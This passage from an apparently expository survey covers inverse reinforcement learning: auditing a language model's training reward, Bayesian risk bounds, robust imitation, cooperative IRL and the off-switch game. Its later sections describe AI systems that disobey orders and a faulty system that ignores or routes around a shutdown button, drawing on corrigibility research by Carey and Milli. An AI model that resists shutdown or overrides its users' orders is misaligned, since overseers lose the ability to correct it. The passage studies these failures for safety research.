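The version that found failures without labels was the best classifier, but its reward was the furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that its reward was the closest, but their results contradict this. Versions based on a different form of IRL show the same pattern. Only the version with toxicity labels learned a reward closer to the true one than standard IRL did, and those labels give information about the true reward that an auditor might not have.

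Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, as any stricter requirement would, but they don't prove that the true reward stays in the set. If the trained model happens to write something more toxic than the original model did, the true reward scores the original model's text higher. The algorithm treats this as a failure and pushes the inferred reward away from the true one. They accept that their method can mistake an ambiguous pair for an error. When few pairs contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, the method did no better than standard IRL, or slightly worse.

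The method nevertheless had practical benefits. On 10,000 comments from a separate dataset, it classified 82% correctly, compared with 77% for standard IRL. Retraining a small model, SmolLM2-360M, left about 6% of its outputs toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard one and 4% with the true one. A reward can evidently reduce toxicity without closely matching the reward used in the original training.

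### Why this is easier than auditing a person

A known reward allows a direct check, but it also comes with a training procedure that makes inference unusually easy. The researchers trained each model to maximise its reward R minus λ times its KL divergence from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the result is

P_trained(o) ∝ P_original(o) exp(R(o) / λ).

Now take two texts, a and b, written for the same prompt, one by each model. The probability that a is the trained model's text works out as

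1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)] / λ)).

The Alignment Auditor assumes this formula, with α = 1/λ. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the behavioural model is still approximately right by construction. Because the researchers built the planner, they hardly face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a planner from a reward.

For people, we have neither such a formula nor a version of them from before they acquired their values. Someone observing the dieter can't compare her meals with those of an otherwise identical woman who doesn't care what she eats. The dieter's values are also unlikely to be as simple as a single toxicity score.

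Even for language models, the check only shows whether IRL recovered the training reward. A model might learn from that reward only to avoid a list of rude words, and still be rude in other ways. An auditor who correctly inferred that the model avoids those words would score worse on this check than one who inferred that it avoids toxicity.

A test closer to the human case would be to train a model with a deliberate flaw that works against its reward, such as ending polite replies with an insult, and hide both the flaw and the reward from the auditor. If the auditor reported that the reward favored insults, it would have mistaken the flaw for part of the reward, as IRL does with people.

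## Acting safely on an inferred reward

A robot that works from an inferred reward has to act even when several rewards fit the demonstrations, whereas an auditor studying a system's behaviour can simply report all the rewards that fit. The robot can estimate how badly its plan might turn out, look for a plan that works acceptably under most of the candidate rewards, or leave the decision to a person.

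### How much a policy might lose

Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the hospital uses it, someone should ask how much worse its policy might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer with samples from the posterior of Bayesian IRL:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute values of the reward weights summing to one.
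2. For each reward, compute the regret the robot's policy would have if that reward were the true one.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest and report the k-th.

The weights need a fixed size because doubling a reward would double the loss without changing any decision. The rank k depends on how cautious the user wants to be. For a bound on the quantile α with 95% confidence,

k = ⌈Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

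where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose ten independently sampled rewards give losses of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 2.7. For the median, α is 0.5 and the formula gives 7.1, which rounds up to 8. The eighth loss is 0.6, so the robot can report with about 95% confidence that its loss is at most 0.6 under at least half of the posterior. For the 0.9 quantile, the formula gives 11 after rounding up, so ten samples are too few. The largest of ten losses has only a 65% chance of reaching the true 0.9 quantile, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 samples.

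Brown and Niekum tested the bound with simulated demonstrators on 200 random nine-by-nine gridworlds with eight types of terrain. They compared it with an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which limits the loss for any true reward.

| Demonstrations | Bound on the 0.95 quantile | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The earlier bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. With only a few demonstrations it is useless, because it exceeds 10, the most any policy in these gridworlds can lose. The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of the trials.

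The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier bound, which doesn't rely on a posterior. The new bound's 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. If the posterior is wrong, the bound can be wrong no matter how many samples are drawn. Brown and Niekum saw this when their simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With the reliability parameter at 50, the method treated some of those random actions as deliberate, and its bound often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

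In a driving simulator, they used the bound to rank three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided other cars but preferred the right lane, one changed lanes at random, and one tried to hit other cars. Their bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which is the correct order. A simpler bound, which assumes that the reward depends entirely on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration, ranked the safe policy last. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in a lane, so the simpler bound penalised the safe policy's lane choice more than the other policies' collisions.

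### Hedging against a rare hazard

A robot can use a bound to reject a policy, but it still needs a better one. Optimizing for the average reward over the posterior gives the highest expected return, but can leave a small chance of disaster.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a red floor that no demonstrator ever crossed. The robot assigns a 95% probability to the floor being harmless and 5% to it being hazardous.

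| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the floor is harmless | 10 | 4 |
| Return if it is hazardous | −100 | 4 |
| Average return | 4.5 | 4 |
| Return exceeded or equalled with 90% probability | 10 | 4 |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | −45 | 4 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward takes the shortcut. A robot that uses the value at risk (fourth row) also takes it, because that measure leaves out the worst 10% of cases and the hazard has a probability of only 5%. The conditional value at risk (CVaR, last row) averages over the bad cases, so it reflects how bad they are.

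Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where ψ measures how well the policy does under reward R, and CVaR_α averages over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With λ = 1, BROIL follows the average reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. With α = 0.9, the delivery robot takes the detour unless λ is above 0.99.

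Earlier cautious methods optimised for the worst reward that fits the evidence. If the chance of a hazard were one in a million, they would still take the detour, whereas BROIL with α = 0.9 would take the shortcut. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, but linear programming can solve BROIL's CVaR problem when the environment is known and has a finite number of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and actions and to unknown environments.

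Both case studies in the 2020 paper are toy problems. In the first, a factory can replace a machine's parts at a fairly predictable cost or let the machine age, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy that is optimal for the average reward never replaces parts. With λ = 0, the factory always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ lower the average return a little and improve the worst cases a lot.

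In the second, a robot sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator avoids red, but the demonstration doesn't show how bad red is or what to do in the top right corner, where the quickest exit crosses red cells. The policy for the average reward takes this shortcut. With λ = 0, BROIL's behavior depends on ψ. If ψ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, the robot avoids red completely, because crossing it could make the robot do much worse than the demonstrator. If ψ is the return alone, the robot cuts through a red cell, because white cells may be costly too, which makes a long walk over them risky.

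Someone therefore has to decide what the robot should be cautious about and how cautious it should be. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and may not match people's idea of safe behaviour. In the second study, they judged the policies by their returns across the posterior, not by a known true reward, so they didn't test what happens when the posterior is wrong. If the delivery robot gave the hazard zero probability, it would take the shortcut at every value of λ.

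### Risk estimates for Atari games

Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which can take more than ten hours for an Atari game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by replacing the likelihood of actions with T-REX's likelihood of rankings. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a neural network to summarise each screen in 64 numbers. It then freezes the network and samples only the weights w that turn those numbers into a reward.

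A policy's return is then w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of the 64 numbers over a typical game. The robot has to estimate Φ only once to evaluate the policy under every sampled reward. With 66 ranked pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes.

Policies trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested and beat T-REX in three of them. In Beam Rider, they scored 5,505 on average, compared with 3,336 for T-REX. In Enduro, training on the average reward led to a score of 488, compared with 135 for the most probable reward. In small gridworlds, Bayesian REX did better than ordinary Bayesian IRL when the demonstrations were poor but ranked, and worse when there were more than five optimal demonstrations.

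The samples also give a risk estimate for any policy, measured here as the 5th percentile of its return over the posterior. Brown and colleagues compared partly trained agents with a policy that does nothing.

| Game and policy | Predicted average | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
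| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game going until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. The learned reward apparently increases a little with each step, so this policy ranks first by average reward, but the problem is visible at the 5th percentile.

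In Breakout, however, the agent with by far the best true score also had the worst 5th percentile. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and the rankings gave no evidence about whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. A user who chose by the 5th percentile would have picked the agent that scored 41. The estimate detects unfamiliar behaviour, which may be much worse or much better than the demonstrations.

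Brown and colleagues resolved this by asking for more information. They added one game by the high-scoring agent, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one game of doing nothing, ranked below them. The agent's 5th percentile rose to 289.1, and the 5th percentile for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

They also evaluated games by human players with different intentions. In Beam Rider, one person played well, one played badly, one sought out enemy bullets, and one moved and fired convincingly while trying not to hit anything. All four games lasted equally long, so they couldn't be ranked by survival time. Ranking them by either the predicted average or the 5th percentile gave the correct order, and the same was true for four styles of driving in Enduro. The test covered only eight games, and the players were acting out assigned roles.

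### Experts who know more than the learner

A cautious learner may also lack facts that the expert had, which can make copying her dangerous however well she did. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, illustrate this with two doors. One hides gold, worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, worth −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold. A learner that doesn't know sees her open each door half the time. If it copies those frequencies, its average return is −45.

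The learner could listen at the doors first. If its hearing is perfect and we ignore discounting, listening is better than guessing as long as it reduces the reward by less than 55. But the expert never needed to listen, so her demonstrations contain no information about how much listening reduces the reward, and an IRL algorithm may penalise it like any other behaviour she never showed.

Vuorio and colleagues' method, BIG, gets the missing information from a prior. It first infers the reward for gold and tigers from the demonstrations, allowing for what each expert knew. It then adds a prior on the penalty for exploring with actions that a designer has marked as suitable. Finally, it computes the best policy for a learner that updates its beliefs about the tiger as it acts.

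Without the first step, information that the expert had but the learner lacks could distort the inferred reward, as it did when the doctors' records lacked blood pressure. In another example from Vuorio and colleagues, an expert seems to prefer a costly route, but only because the free one is closed 90% of the time. BIG infers which routes were open and recovers a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

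In the tiger problem, BIG listened more as the prior made listening more attractive, and it never opened a door when the prior made listening as rewarding as finding gold. In a larger gridworld that it saw as images, a middle range of priors led to about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward. These were all simulations, and the learner had the correct formula for updating its beliefs about the hidden facts. The designer must also know which actions are safe to explore with. Listening at a door is clearly safe, but a robot that steps on a red floor to test whether it is hazardous may be destroyed.

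### Learning from someone who wants to teach

A person can often tell the robot what it needs to know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot is rewarded when she gets what she wants, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it brings her coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

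In this game, the person has a reason to teach the robot, and the best way to teach may not be to do the task well. Suppose she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to behave that way concludes only that she prefers staples, and it makes 90 of them, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

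Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 random rewards in each condition. A maximum entropy learner learned more from demonstrations that visited several rewarding places than from those that went straight to the best place and stayed there. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would teach this way. But it suggests that an algorithm may misread a helpful teacher if it assumes she is only trying to do the task.

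*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related limit on learning from people who aren't trying to teach. Suppose a person who wants tea can only use the kettle, while a person who wants any hot drink is equally likely to use the kettle or the coffee machine. If each goal initially has a probability of 50%, seeing the person go to the kettle raises the probability that they want tea to only 67%, even if they never make mistakes.

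### Why uncertainty can lead to deference

The same kind of game gives a robot a reason to let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value U to the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out the robot's options, which are to act, to switch itself off for a value of 0, or to let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the third option is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of either of the others.

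Suppose an action's value U is 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a human is worth 6 if she always stops the bad action and allows the good one. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as she errs less than 40% of the time.

The robot's incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 95%, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if she errs less than 5% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring. Going ahead does no harm if that certainty is justified, but a robot with the wrong model can be just as certain that a harmful action is good.

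### When the model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's reward from their orders and then decides whether to obey. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys, which it can do only by disobeying some orders.

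For example, suppose a woman always prefers tea but orders coffee by mistake one time in five. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time, while a robot that has learned her preference always brings tea and is always right. Now suppose instead that she prefers coffee on cold days, which are one day in five, and the learning robot's model doesn't include temperature. Her orders look the same to the robot, so it still dismisses the ones for coffee as mistakes. It is wrong on every cold day, when an obedient robot would be right.

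Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose reward models lacked a relevant feature obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still outperformed blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones.

They also recommend that the robot act on the reward that makes a person's orders most probable, ignoring any prior. If the size of the rewards is limited, such a robot obeys her first order whenever some reward in its model would make that order the best choice. The robot can therefore use a first order it is inclined to refuse to detect that its model is too simple. Suppose it assumes that she likes her tea either as sweet as possible or as unsweetened as possible. No reward in its model then makes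 one spoonful of sugar better than both none and two. If her first order is for one spoonful, the robot's inclination to refuse indicates that its model is missing something, and it can default to obeying her.

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. This is a matter of corrigibility, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes as cooperating with corrective interventions despite default incentives to resist them. In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ, but the system considers both values equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the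 system to calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

The faulty system values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person tells it. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because no value of θ would change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average return by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy gives the person a positive average return. Adding a shutdown button after the risky choice changes nothing, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

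Carey then considers several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and press the button if the system takes the other one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the button, the faulty system takes it.
- If the system gets a large reward for shutting down, it also shuts down when it is working properly, and is no use to anyone.
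- If shutting down earns it exactly what it would otherwise have expected at that point, it accepts the button when avoiding it costs a little. It avoids the button when doing so gains it a little, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

These games prove that deference can fail, but not that it often will, and their 10% error rate is invented. Defenders of deference can answer that a system with a broad enough prior would allow for a sign error. Carey replies that nobody can compute with a prior over everything that might matter, and that real systems will use approximations with errors of their own. Milli and colleagues also propose that the robot obey for a fixed number of steps and check whether its model predicts the person's orders. With enough cold days in the trial, this check would reveal that the model leaves out temperature. But it would miss a model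 that has both the dieter's reward and her planner backwards, because that model predicts her orders perfectly.

Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified module instead of an entire prior and reward model, but Carey's examples don't show how to build a module that the rest of the system has no reason to avoid. Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience while the robots' models are imperfect.

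### Small average errors and large regret

Developers usually check a learned reward by measuring its average error on data similar to its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can pass this test and still lead to a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. As with causal confusion, the mismatch arises when optimisation moves the policy away from the data, and a single rare error in the learned reward is enough to cause it.

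Suppose drivers can take a main road worth 0.5, a back road worth 0.9, or a flooded ford worth 0. In the records, 89.9% took the main road, 10% the back road and 0.1% the ford. The learned reward is correct for both roads but assigns the ford a value of 1. Its average error over these records is 0.001, yet a planner that maximises it sends every driver through the ford, for a regret of 0.9.

A low enough error does rule this out. If every option makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the regret in a single choice like this one can't exceed ε/p. With p = 0.001, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution, but that for any fixed error, some realistic distributions allow high regret.

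A common remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its original policy. The table shows this penalty applied to the drivers, with the recorded behaviour as the original policy.

| Penalty strength λ | Main road | Back road | Ford | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 45% | 0.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
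| 0.1 | 14% | 84% | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A moderate penalty works well here, but it is hard to choose because the learned reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, while the true reward, which the developer can't see, rises and then collapses. Making the ford rarer in the data doesn't help much. Cutting its share by a factor of a thousand would cut the average error by the same factor, but the divergence for sending everyone there would only double, from 6.9 to 13.8. Fluri and colleagues prove that problems of this kind persist under regularisation.

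Their theorems show what can happen but not how often. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, regret was only weakly related to error in the inferred reward, which is slight evidence that the two kinds of error differ in practice.

A learner that keeps a posterior over rewards has some protection. Because so few crossings were recorded, the posterior for the ford's reward should be wide, and BROIL would then tend to keep drivers out of the ford. But if the features describe a road only by length and speed limit, they don't distinguish the ford from any other short road. The demonstrations include thousands of those, so the posterior for the ford will be narrow as well.
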